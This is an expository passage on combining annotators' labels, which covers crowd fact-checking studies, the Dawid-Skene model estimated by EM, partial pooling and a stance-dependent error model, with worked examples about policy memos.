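Fact-checking is a demanding test of averaging because the items are often political and researchers can compare the crowd with professionals. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's algorithms had selected, partly for being likely to mislead. They had 1,128 Americans each rate the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The researchers then simulated small, politically balanced crowds.

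The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When annotators could see who had published the article, the mean rating of 8 annotators correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.58, and the mean of 22 correlated at 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small balanced crowd can match professionals.

That comparison favours the crowd, since the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. If the three are about equally variable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. The crowd's result is still impressive for people who had read only a headline and a sentence.

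Selecting better annotators didn't help much. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, as did people with more political knowledge compared to those with less. But a crowd of 26 drawn only from Democrats, or only from the more politically knowledgeable half, did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd. Selection did roughly halve the number of annotators needed to match the correlation between fact-checkers. These results support simple averaging, but they don't rule out gains from finer weighting, which Allen and colleagues suggest as future work.

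Resnick and colleagues made the comparison with professionals more even by scoring every panel, whether of journalists or of lay annotators, against a single journalist outside the panel. The annotators judged how misleading 368 articles were. One group only read each article, another also had to search for evidence, and a third reviewed links that the searchers had found.

| | Reading only | Own search | Shared links |
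|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative means, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles from Allen and colleagues' set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Annotators needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Annotators needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which articles were misleading, so much of the ranking did not depend on stance. Stance still had an effect, however, and adding annotators did not remove it. Among annotators who searched for evidence, the mean ratings of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94, while those of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at 0.88. The two correlations would be about the same if stance made no difference.

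Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. People who read the same links agreed with one another most, but 54 of them could not match three journalists, while about 15 people who searched separately could. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led annotators to make the same mistakes. Evidence also doesn't always overcome opinion. In some of the worst errors Soprano examined, annotators chose "True" even though they had found a fact-check with the correct verdict, and some had even written that the statement was false.

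Crowds did worse on recent news. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report that both random and ideologically balanced crowds agreed with the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single fact-checker. All the articles came from low-quality sources, and fact-checking organisations had often not yet examined them. Many of the articles Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so their accuracy was already well established. Sanderson and Tucker's annotators also received the full article instead of the headline, so the difference in results has several possible causes.

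### Partisan averages on tweets

t'Serstevens and colleagues looked at a case where the two sides seemed to have almost nothing in common. They collected ratings from 2,030 Americans on 5,513 tweets about COVID-19 and politics, with an average of 7.7 ratings per tweet. The plain mean had a correlation of 0.77 with the balanced average, but the correlation between the Democrats' and the Republicans' means was −0.04. On one tweet about crime, inflation and immigration, Democrats gave an average accuracy of 1.67 out of 4 and Republicans gave 4.00.

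t'Serstevens and colleagues see this as evidence of deep polarisation over what is true. Much of the missing agreement could be noise, however, because each party's mean rested on about three ratings. The correlation between younger and older annotators was only 0.09, and between men and women 0.13. It is unlikely that men and women have almost unrelated ideas of which tweets are accurate. Many tweets also contained little that anyone could verify. The model did find that the parties differed by topic, so stance had some effect, but −0.04 greatly exaggerates the disagreement that a larger number of ratings would show.

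The choice of average still changed the conclusions. When t'Serstevens and colleagues used either the population-weighted or the balanced average to decide which tweets were false, Democrats were less likely than the average user to share false tweets. When they counted only Republican ratings, Republicans were less likely to share false tweets. The study had no fact-checker benchmark, so its results don't show which average was closest to the truth.

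### From news articles to advice

The fact-checking results don't transfer easily to a memo on a congestion charge. Annotators who judge an old news story may remember how it turned out or find a published correction, but nobody can look up whether the memo gave the right advice. Allen and colleagues also found that the crowd did much worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Given one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that most had not, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher at least 90 per cent of the time when all three fact-checkers agreed on each article. That fell to 74 to 78 per cent when they disagreed. A contested memo is more like the articles they disagreed on. Part of the drop may come from the benchmark, though, since a crowd can be right and still contradict the majority of a divided panel.

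The professional journalists used as the benchmark may themselves be biased. Among annotators who only read the article, 3.5 liberals were enough to match one journalist, while 18 conservatives were not. Liberals may have been better judges, or they may have shared the journalists' politics, and Resnick and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations. A balanced crowd that agrees with journalists could therefore share a bias with them.

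Allen and colleagues expect partisan biases to be symmetric and therefore to cancel in a balanced crowd, but they did not measure this directly. They also note that the two American parties are similar in size, and that in other settings a majority could rate falsehoods about a marginalised group as true. For a congestion charge, the relevant groups might be daily drivers and people who live beside busy roads, and their biases may not be equally strong. Treating those biases as equal and opposite is an anchor, an assumption that fixes something the labels cannot determine. The developer can measure the gap between the two groups' means, but the midpoint is correct only if both groups are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

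## The case for estimating each annotator's reliability

Averaging gives the same weight to an economist who spends an hour on the congestion memo and to someone who answers "sound" after reading the title. A developer with gold labels could count how often each annotator is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these error rates without gold labels. In the medical problem they studied, several doctors question the same patients and record different answers, and nobody can establish the "true" response. If one doctor often disagrees when most of the others agree, that is evidence about that doctor's reliability and affects how much to trust their answer about the next patient.

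### The Dawid–Skene model

In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has a hidden true label, which for the memos is "sound" or "unsound". Let π(k) be the share of memos whose true label is k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that j gives the label l to a memo whose true label is k. With two labels, the matrix has only two free numbers, which are the shares of sound and unsound memos that the annotator accepts.

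The probability of all the labels on memo i is

P(labels on memo i) = Σ_k π(k) × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij),

where y_ij is the label that annotator j gave, and the product covers everyone who labelled the memo. Multiplying these probabilities for all the memos gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset under given values of π and θ. Dawid and Skene looked for the values that make it as large as possible.

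The product over annotators relies on the model's main assumption, that annotators' judgements are conditionally independent given the true label. Two annotators may agree often because both can recognise a sound memo, but among the sound memos, one annotator's judgement must not help predict the other's. The model therefore attributes all agreement beyond chance to the true label. This is wrong if annotators share a reason for making the same mistake, such as a liking for polished prose.

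Estimating the confusion matrices would be easy if the true labels were known, since one could simply count. Inferring the true labels would also be easy if the matrices were known, by Bayes' rule. The EM algorithm (for expectation–maximisation) alternates between the two tasks, starting from a guess. In the E-step, it calculates the probability that each memo has each true label:

q_i(k) = π(k) Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π(m) Π_j θ_j(m, y_ij).

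In the M-step, it recalculates the confusion matrices by counting, with each memo counted as partly sound and partly unsound:

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over memos that j labelled l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all memos that j labelled).

The new π(k) is the average of q_i(k) over all memos.

### One round of EM

Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cal, have labelled four memos. A common first guess is the share of annotators who answered "sound".

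| Memo | Ana | Ben | Cal | Starting probability of "sound" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Sound | Sound | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Sound | Sound | Unsound | 2/3 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Unsound | Unsound | Sound | 1/3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound | 0 | 0.02 |

In the M-step, the starting probabilities add up to 2, which gives two sound memos and two unsound ones, so π is one half for each. Ana accepted memos 1 and 2, which count as 1 + 2/3 sound memos out of 2, so her estimated rate of accepting sound memos is 5/6. The same two memos count as 1/3 of an unsound memo out of 2, so her rate of accepting unsound ones is 1/6. Ben's rates are the same. Cal accepted memos 1 and 3, which gives rates of 2/3 for sound memos and 1/3 for unsound ones.

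The E-step then applies these rates to each memo. For memo 2, the joint probability of the three labels and "sound" is 1/2 × 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/3 = 0.116, and the joint probability of the three labels and "unsound" is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/6 × 2/3 = 0.009. The probability that the memo is sound, given the labels, is 0.116/(0.116 + 0.009), or about 0.93. Cal's objection now counts for less because Cal agrees with the others less often than they agree with each other.

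With further rounds, the estimated accuracies of Ana and Ben approach 100%, and Cal's approaches 50%. Four memos are too few to show that anyone is infallible, and the estimates would be the same if Ana and Ben agreed only because they shared a stance.

The result can also depend on the first guess. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that EM is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve, although Dawid and Skene describe it as a "slow but sure" way to obtain the estimates. If every memo starts at 0.5, each annotator gets the same rates for sound and unsound memos, and nothing changes after that. Analysts often run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

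### Advantages over a vote

Taking logarithms shows how the model weighs the labels. The log-odds that a memo is sound are

ln[π(sound)/π(unsound)] + Σ_j ln[θ_j(sound, y_ij)/θ_j(unsound, y_ij)].

Each label adds a term to the log-odds. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of memo adds ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of the label they give. One who is right 60 per cent of the time adds 0.41, so one 90 per cent annotator outweighs five 60 per cent annotators. On a panel with one 90 per cent annotator and two 60 per cent annotators, a majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time. Once the model has learned the error rates, it gives the same answer as the 90 per cent annotator, so it is right 90 per cent of the time.

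An annotator who is right only 10 per cent of the time is as useful to the model as one who is right 90 per cent of the time. Such an annotator may have misread the instructions and swapped the two answers, so they contribute 2.20 against the label they give. If this person replaced the accurate annotator on the panel, the majority vote would be right 41 per cent of the time, while the model would still be right 90 per cent of the time. An annotator who ignores the memo contributes zero, whichever answer they favour.

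The confusion matrix also gives an annotator's two answers different weights, which a single reliability weight can't do. For the lenient annotator from the memo example, with acceptance rates of 85 and 50 per cent, "sound" adds 0.53 to the log-odds and "unsound" subtracts 1.20. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third, more accurate annotator chooses category 2. The model assigns category 1 a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because category 1 has a share of only 0.2, but its probability would still be only 0.34 if both categories were equally common.

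Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to 45 English words with several meanings. On a crowdsourcing site, 228 people chose the meaning of each word in about 1,000 sentences, with up to 25 labels collected per sentence. For 42 of the words, at least 80 per cent of the inferred meanings had a probability above 0.99. A majority vote provides no such measure of confidence, but the probabilities are reliable only if the independence assumption holds.

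Majority voting can be accurate without estimates of each annotator's reliability. In *A Correlated Worker Model for Grouped, Imbalanced and Multitask Data*, Nguyen, Wallace and Lease describe three annotators, two of whom are always right and one always wrong. Majority voting gets every label right in this case, even though it gives the annotators equal weight. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) found that models with a confusion matrix for each annotator had lower average accuracy than majority voting on datasets with many labels per item.

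### Partial pooling

Estimating a confusion matrix takes many labels, and most annotators provide few. In Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players annotate how phrases in a text refer to one another, half of the 294 players in one dataset had labelled 13 items or fewer. With four possible labels, each player's matrix has 12 numbers to estimate. Some matrices would have almost as many unknowns as labels, and the estimates would mostly reflect chance.

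*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues) sorts models by how they handle differences between annotators. A pooled model uses one confusion matrix for all annotators, which is easy to estimate but ignores differences in skill. An unpooled model, such as the original Dawid–Skene model, estimates a separate matrix for each annotator. A partially pooled model treats annotators as members of a population and pulls each annotator's estimate towards the population's, with a stronger pull for those who gave fewer labels.

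Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, used a simple version of this idea. They gave each row of the confusion matrix a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that works like a stock of imaginary labels. With their usual setting and two possible labels, it is as if every annotator had already judged five sound memos and accepted four of them. If the annotator has in fact judged n sound memos, the estimated rate of accepting them is

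(n × annotator's own rate + 5 × 0.8) / (n + 5).

An annotator who rejected all three of the sound memos they saw gets an estimate of 4/8 = 0.5 instead of 0. If the rate were exactly 0, any memo this annotator accepted would have to be unsound, however many other people accepted it. After 300 such rejections, the estimate would be about 0.01, and the imaginary labels would have little effect on it.

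Liu and Wang tested this on simulated labels from three annotators, generated from the Dawid–Skene model itself. With 2,000 items or more, the plain model recovered the true labels slightly better than the version with the prior. With fewer items, the plain model's accuracy fell quickly, while the version with the prior stayed above 90 per cent even with only a handful. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 80 per cent of the items had the same true label, and always guessing that label would have been right just as often.

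Liu and Wang chose the 0.8 in advance, whereas a hierarchical model estimates the population's average, and how much annotators differ, from the data. Paun and colleagues do this with a logistic-normal prior. With two labels, the log-odds that annotator j accepts a sound memo come from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the model estimates. When annotators are much alike, σ is small and the model pools them strongly, but it leaves them nearly separate when they differ widely. Paun and colleagues found that unpooled models could overfit and so predict unseen labels less well.

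Nguyen and colleagues also let an annotator's two acceptance rates be correlated, which helps when one kind of item is rare. In a project to find reports of randomised trials among 151,224 medical citations, fewer than 5 per cent of the citations were relevant, so there was little direct evidence of how well each annotator recognised them. An annotator's record on irrelevant citations could supply some of the missing information. However, most of the improvement came from knowing which annotators were novices and which were experts, and pooling each group separately.

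### Communities and item difficulty

Pooling annotators towards one average works badly if there is no typical annotator. Paun and colleagues think this is why their hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene did worse than the original on Phrase Detectives, where a few skilled players supplied most of the labels, many weaker players supplied the rest, and the average described neither group.

Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014) infer such groups from the data in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*. In their model, each annotator belongs to a hidden community with its own confusion matrix. The model converts each row of that matrix to a set of scores, adds normally distributed noise to get the annotator's own scores, and converts these back to probabilities. The estimated confusion matrix for an annotator with few labels therefore stays close to that of a community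 instead of that of the whole crowd. They choose the number of communities by comparing the probability of the data under each number, averaged over all the other unknowns.

In one dataset that Venanzi and colleagues used, annotators compared two pages of search results and could prefer either page or neither. The model found four communities. Only 4 per cent of the annotators were in the accurate one, and another 15 per cent were in one that was mostly accurate. A community with 47 per cent of the annotators nearly always preferred one page or the other, and one with 34 per cent nearly always chose neither. These communities differ in how they use the scale, which a confusion matrix can represent, but none of them favours one side of a dispute. Venanzi and colleagues report the largest gains in accuracy when labels were few.

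Other versions let items differ in difficulty. In one model that Paun and colleagues tested, the log-odds of a correct label depend on the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty. An annotator with log-odds of 2.2 on an average memo is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time on a memo with a difficulty of 1.8. A difficulty term shifts every annotator's accuracy the same way, so it cannot represent the effect of a memo's direction, which shifts supporters' and opponents' accuracy in opposite ways.

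### Direction in place of soundness

Stance-dependent error breaks conditional independence. In the memo example, where the four kinds of memo are equally common, two supporters give the same label to 71 per cent of memos, while a supporter and an opponent agree on only 41 per cent, less than the 50 per cent expected if they labelled by tossing coins. A memo's soundness makes all annotators more likely to agree, but its direction has a larger effect and makes supporters and opponents more likely to disagree. A model with one hidden variable has to explain all of this agreement and disagreement with that variable.

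Two of the ways it could divide the memos into classes are of interest here.

| How the model divides the memos | Supporters accept | Opponents accept | Uncertainty per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound / unsound | 67.5% / 32.5% | 67.5% / 32.5% | 0.91 bits |
| Supporting / opposing | 77.5% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 77.5% | 0.77 bits |

The last column is the entropy of a label once the memo's class is known, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for an acceptance rate of p. A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a perfectly predictable label has none. Lower entropy means a higher likelihood. Inferring each memo's class adds at most 1 bit per memo under either division, so with many labels per memo, the difference of 0.14 bits per label determines which division has the higher likelihood. When the pool is evenly divided, every other way of sorting the four kinds of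 memo into two classes also has a lower likelihood than sorting by direction.

The best two-class fit therefore recovers which side each memo is on and treats this as the true label. Supporters appear to be 77.5 per cent accurate, and opponents appear to have swapped the two answers. The same feature that let the model use a reversed annotator's answers makes it count every opponent's approval as evidence against a memo.

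If 4 of 10 supporters and 9 of 10 opponents accept a sound opposing memo, it gets 13 of 20 votes, so a majority vote accepts it. The fitted model gives each label a weight of ln(0.775/0.225), or 1.24, and reverses the sign for opponents. If the analyst has named the supporters' preferred class "sound", the model puts the memo's log-odds of being sound at −12.4, or a probability of about 1 in 235,000. Over all four kinds of memo, this model is right half the time, no better than guessing, while a majority vote of enough annotators from the same pool gets all four right.

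EM may not find this solution. If it starts from the vote shares of an evenly divided pool, with enough labels per memo, its initial estimate is close to soundness and it can stay at a local optimum there. An analyst who takes the usual precaution of trying many starting points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood would replace the useful answer with the wrong one.

A prior belief that annotators are usually right also helps for a while, because it penalizes treating half of them as reversed. With Liu and Wang's prior, the penalty is roughly 4 bits per annotator. Each label adds 0.14 bits in the other direction, so collecting more data makes the estimate worse, and the labels outweigh the prior once each annotator has given about 30 of them.

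The risk of this failure is greatest when people react mainly to a memo's conclusion and the memos argue for both sides. In the example, the best two-class fit divides the memos by direction because direction affects acceptance more than soundness does. If direction affected acceptance less, the best fit would divide them by soundness. Liberals and conservatives in the fact-checking studies largely agreed about which articles were misleading, so a two-class fit to their labels would probably divide the articles by accuracy. If all the memos supported the policy, supporters would look lenient and opponents strict, which ordinary confusion matrices can represent.

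### More classes and more communities

A defender of the approach can reply that two classes are too few. The number of hidden classes doesn't have to equal the number of possible labels. With four classes, the model can give each kind of memo its own acceptance rates, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.63 bits per label. Given enough data, the fit would separate the four kinds correctly.

It would not name them, however. The analyst would receive four groups of memos and two camps of annotators, with these acceptance rates:

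| Group of memos | First camp accepts | Second camp accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 95% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% |

The first camp prefers groups 1 and 2, and the second prefers groups 3 and 4, so these pairs probably differ in direction. Groups 1 and 3 get more approval overall than groups 2 and 4. This could be because their memos are sounder, but it could equally be because of polish, length or a confident tone, if both camps like these. The analyst would have to read some of the memos to find out, or assume that whatever both camps approve of is quality.

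Community models can account for differences among annotators but not among memos. With two classes of memo, a community model would put supporters in one community and opponents in another, whose confusion matrix is reversed. This describes the crowd well, but partial pooling gives the reversed matrix even to an opponent who has labelled only five memos, so the model starts wrongly counting their approvals as objections before it has much evidence about them. The model also can't distinguish a community of opponents from one of vandals or people who misunderstood the buttons.

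Recording each annotator's stance would at least identify the communities, but pooling supporters and opponents separately, as Nguyen and colleagues did with novices and experts, does not correct the error. When the hidden classes are "sound" and "unsound", both groups have exactly the same confusion matrix. The model can distinguish their opposite errors only if it also includes which side each memo supports.

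## The case for error rates that depend on stance

The third approach gives each annotator two confusion matrices, one for memos on their own side and one for memos on the other.

### From one confusion matrix to two

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that an annotator's response depends on an item "only through its label" (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). Adding stance lets the response also depend on whether the memo agrees with the annotator, so each annotator has four acceptance rates instead of two.

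Four separate rates per annotator take many labels to estimate. A more economical version builds them from one effect of the true label and one effect of agreement. From here on, i stands for an annotator and j for a memo. Let stance_i be +1 for a supporter and −1 for an opponent, and let direction_j be +1 for a memo that supports the policy and −1 for one that opposes it. The product of the two is +1 when the memo agrees with the annotator and −1 when it doesn't. The stance-dependent confusion matrix is then

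log-odds that i calls j sound = τ(true label of j) + b_i × stance_i × direction_j.

The term τ has one value for sound memos and another for unsound ones. The coefficient b_i is the strength of annotator i's prior-agreement effect. If b_i is zero, the annotator has an ordinary confusion matrix. If b_i is negative, the annotator judges memos on their own side more harshly.

The memo example is a special case of the model. Annotators accept 95 per cent of sound memos on their own side and 40 per cent of those on the other side. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and −0.41, each 1.67 from their midpoint of 1.27. For unsound memos the log-odds are 0.41 and −2.94, each 1.67 from their midpoint of −1.27. Setting τ to 1.27 for sound memos and −1.27 for unsound ones, with b = 1.67 for everyone, therefore reproduces all four rates. A single b may not fit real rates. If partisanship affected people's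 judgement of bad memos more than of good ones, the model would need a separate b for each true label.

Stance can also be a matter of degree. An annotator with no view gets a stance of 0, and the formula predicts that they will accept 78 per cent of sound memos and 22 per cent of unsound ones. Someone who leans slightly towards the policy might get 0.5, if the analyst assumes that the effect is proportional to the strength of the stance.

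Statisticians would call this a latent class model with covariates. According to *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021), a covariate can be related to the probability that a case belongs to a hidden class, to the probability of each response, or to both. A memo's direction could matter in both ways. The arguments for a congestion charge may be better, so that more of the supporting memos are sound, and supporters of the charge may also accept those memos too readily. The b_i term represents only the second effect.

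### A posterior with known error rates

Suppose that nine supporters and one opponent of the policy read a memo in favour of it. Six supporters call the memo sound, while the other three and the opponent call it unsound, so the vote is 6 to 4 for "sound". Assume the error rates from the memo example and even prior odds that the memo is sound. By Bayes' rule, each label multiplies those odds by the probability of that label if the memo is sound, divided by its probability if the memo is unsound.

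| Label | From an annotator on the memo's side | From an annotator on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 | 0.40/0.05 = 8 |
| "Unsound" | 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 | 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 |

The odds that the memo is sound are therefore 1.58⁶ × 0.125³ × 0.63, or about 0.019, which is a probability of 2 per cent. A supporter's approval is weak evidence that a memo is sound, because supporters also approve most unsound memos on their side, but they rarely reject a sound one, so a rejection is strong evidence that the memo is unsound. Fewer than one in a hundred sound memos would get three or more rejections from nine supporters, compared with about three in four unsound ones.

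An ordinary confusion matrix with the correct average rates (67.5 and 32.5 per cent) would give every label the same weight and estimate the probability at 81 per cent. The balanced average comes closer here, as the next table shows. In each row, the one opponent rejects the memo.

| Supporters who accept, out of 9 | Votes for "sound", out of 10 | Balanced average | Probability that the memo is sound |
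|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.33 | 2% |

The balanced average rejects the memo in the bottom row but gives a tie in the top row, which is the small-panel problem described earlier. The stance model gives the opponent's rejection very little weight because opponents reject most memos of this kind. It also gives the opposing memo with 13 of 20 votes a 99.95 per cent probability of being sound, which is correct, whereas the two-class Dawid–Skene fit rejected that memo.

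These probabilities are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them. With τ still at ±1.27, the probability in the bottom row is 93 per cent if b is 0, 58 per cent if b is 0.5 and 15 per cent if b is 1. An analyst who overestimates b will confidently reject memos that deserve acceptance. Careless annotators also affect the result, because it depends heavily on three rejections. If annotators clicked at random on one memo in ten and otherwise behaved as in the example, the probability would be about 10 per cent instead of 2. The calculation also assumes conditional independence, as Dawid–Skene does, so it overstates the evidence if all three supporters disliked the memo's tone.

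### Why the memo's direction has to be in the model

Researchers who record the annotators' politics sometimes add only that to the model:

log-odds that i calls j sound = τ(true label of j) + g × stance_i.

Here g raises or lowers a supporter's acceptance of every memo by the same amount, whichever side the memo is on, so it measures how much more lenient supporters are than opponents. In the memo example, with the four kinds of memo equally common, both groups accept half of what they read. The best estimate of g is then zero, and an analyst would conclude that stance has no effect, although agreement raises acceptance by 55 percentage points.

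When most memos favour one side, g is misleading in another way. If 80 per cent of the memos support the policy and half of each kind are sound, supporters accept 66.5 per cent of all memos and opponents 33.5 per cent. Supporters therefore appear lenient in the fitted model, and their approval is given less weight on every memo, including opposing memos, where it is some of the best evidence in the dataset.

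Giving each group its own confusion matrix doesn't solve this. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, GroupAnno, for annotators who judged whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. Native speakers of English called 16.9 per cent of the comments toxic, and non-native speakers 11.8 per cent. GroupAnno draws each annotator's rate of recognising toxic comments from a distribution whose mean is the sum of an overall average, an effect for each demographic group the annotator belongs to, and a personal effect. It models the rate of recognising harmless comments in the same way.

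GroupAnno's group effects suit a case where one group is stricter than another about everything. In the memo example, both groups have the same confusion matrix, so the group effects for stance would be zero. Even where group effects exist, modelling them may improve accuracy only slightly. On a set of meeting transcripts with known labels, GroupAnno inferred 82.5 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent for a method without group effects and 78.6 per cent for majority voting.

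Including direction also prevents the failure described in the previous section, where the best two-class fit sorted memos by side instead of by soundness. Once the model includes each memo's side as an input, a hidden class that repeats this information doesn't improve the fit. In the memo example, the average uncertainty is 0.77 bits per label given only stance and direction. Adding soundness lowers it to 0.63 bits, so with enough labels per memo, the most likely division is by soundness.

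### Priors

With real data, the analyst has to estimate τ, the b_i and the share of sound memos, π, along with the true labels. Partial pooling limits how far the estimates of the b_i spread by treating each b_i as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which the analyst also estimates. The following is one plausible set of priors for the congestion memos.

| Quantity | Prior | What the prior treats as plausible |
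|---|---|---|
| π, the share of sound memos | Beta(2, 2) | Anything from about 9 to 91 per cent |
| τ for sound memos | Normal(1.2, 0.7) | A neutral annotator accepts 46 to 93 per cent of them |
| τ for unsound memos | Normal(−1.2, 0.7) | A neutral annotator accepts 7 to 54 per cent of them |
| μ, the average b | Normal(0, 1) | Agreement multiplies the odds of acceptance by at most about 50, or divides them by as much |
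| σ, the spread of b | Half-normal with scale 0.5 | Most annotators' b is within about 1 of the average |

The prior for μ is centred on zero, so it doesn't assume that annotators favour their own side. A much wider prior, such as Normal(0, 10), would be a strong and strange assumption, though it may look more cautious. It puts more than 60 per cent of the probability on average effects stronger than 5 in either direction. At b = 5, annotators accept 98 per cent of unsound memos on their own side and 2 per cent of sound memos on the other.

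*Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests without a gold standard* (2021) fits a latent class model to tests for blood clots in the leg. It uses existing medical knowledge to set the priors for ultrasound and weakly informative priors for the other tests. More diffuse priors led to diagnostic errors.

We can roughly estimate how much the model pools each annotator's estimate with the group's. The uncertainty of an estimate is one divided by the square root of its information. If the true labels were known, each label an annotator gives in the memo example would provide 0.14 units of information about b_i on average, so twelve labels would provide 1.7 units. With σ = 0.5, the group's distribution contributes 1/0.5² = 4 units. The estimate for an annotator with 12 labels therefore depends roughly 30 per cent on their own labels and 70 per cent on the group. After 120 labels, their own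 labels have about 80 per cent of the weight. When the true labels are unknown, each label provides less information and the group has more weight.

### Estimation by EM and by sampling

EM works much as it does for the Dawid–Skene model:

1. Start each memo's probability of being sound at the balanced average of its labels.
2. In the M-step, set π to the mean of these probabilities. Then fit a logistic regression in which every label appears twice, once as a label on a sound memo and once as a label on an unsound one, weighted by the two probabilities. The predictors are the true label and the product of stance and direction.
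3. In the E-step, recalculate each memo's probability by Bayes' rule, as in the worked example, using the current estimates.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing, and run the whole procedure again from other starting points.

The M-step includes the priors. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) does the same for a related model, maximising the expected log probability of the data plus terms for the priors on ability and difficulty. For the b_i, the added term is a penalty of (b_i − μ)²/(2σ²), which pulls each annotator's value towards the average.

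The spread σ is hard to estimate this way, because if EM maximises over σ and all the b_i together, it can always increase the total by setting every b_i to μ and shrinking σ towards zero. All annotators then get the same estimated bias. An analyst can avoid this by fixing σ in advance or by averaging over the possible values of b_i instead of picking the best ones.

Bayesian sampling does this averaging. A program such as Stan draws several thousand sets of values for π, τ, μ, σ and the b_i, with more plausible sets turning up more often. Stan cannot draw the true labels, because they are categories and not continuous numbers, so the analyst sums over them. The contribution of memo j to the likelihood is

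π × P(labels on j, if sound) + (1 − π) × P(labels on j, if unsound).

After the run, the analyst calculates each memo's probability for every draw and averages the results. If half of the draws had b = 1 and half had b = 1.67, the memo with the 6 to 4 vote would have an average probability of about 9 per cent. EM would use a single value of b, so its probability would not reflect the uncertainty about b.

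Both methods need a rule for naming the two classes. The natural rule is to call the class that a neutral annotator accepts more often "sound", although the annotator could just as well be accepting those memos for their polish as for their soundness.

### Measured stance

An analyst can ask annotators for their stance or infer it from their labels. In *Crowd-Sensing with Polarized Sources*, Al Amin, Abdelzaher and colleagues (2014) present one of the earlier models, which assumes each source's bias is already known. The model allows for a source being less credible when it passes on a claim that suits its side. They used it to reconstruct events from four months of Twitter posts during an Egyptian uprising against the former president. Two camps spread largely separate sets of claims, and a third group's claims overlapped with both. They report that the model's reconstruction was closer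 to real events than those of existing algorithms.

People choose what to tweet, so much of the evidence from tweets lies in what each camp leaves out, whereas an annotator has to label the memo the developer assigns.

The wording of the stance question matters. Soprano found no significant difference between annotators of different parties in how well they told true statements from false ones (p = 0.315), but annotators with different political views did differ significantly (p = 0.01), with liberals doing better. These tests measured accuracy, not favouritism towards one's own side, but they suggest that a developer who wants to know annotators' views on congestion charges should ask about that issue rather than party membership.

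Mistakes in measuring stance also make its estimated effect smaller. Suppose a tenth of the annotators in the memo example are listed with the wrong stance, perhaps because they hurried through the questionnaire. Annotators listed as agreeing with a sound memo then accept it 89.5 per cent of the time, and those listed as disagreeing accept it 45.5 per cent of the time. An analyst who fits one b to all annotators will estimate 1.16 instead of 1.67.

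The most detailed example with measured covariates is *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020). Eight annotators read each of 2,050 statements from American news articles and judged whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the view that global warming is a serious concern. They were reporting what the statement meant, not whether it was true. Luo and colleagues expected people sceptical of global warming to find statements more alarmist, and therefore to choose "agree" more often.

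Their model is ordinal, meaning that it treats the three labels as ordered from "disagree" to "agree". Each judgement depends on a score,

score = q(statement) + w(annotator),

and two estimated thresholds divide the scores into the three labels. The statement's term q comes from a normal distribution around zero. The annotator's term w comes from a normal distribution whose mean depends on measured characteristics: age, sex, education and party in the results they report. This is partial pooling with covariates, as in GroupAnno. Luo and colleagues fitted the model in Stan with five chains of 2,000 draws each, and discarded the first half of each chain.

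Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as others to choose "agree", which would raise a typical rate of 38 per cent to 40. Women were 1.04 times as likely as men to choose it. Both effects are far smaller than the one in the memo example, possibly because it is easier to be fair about what a sentence means than about whether it is right.

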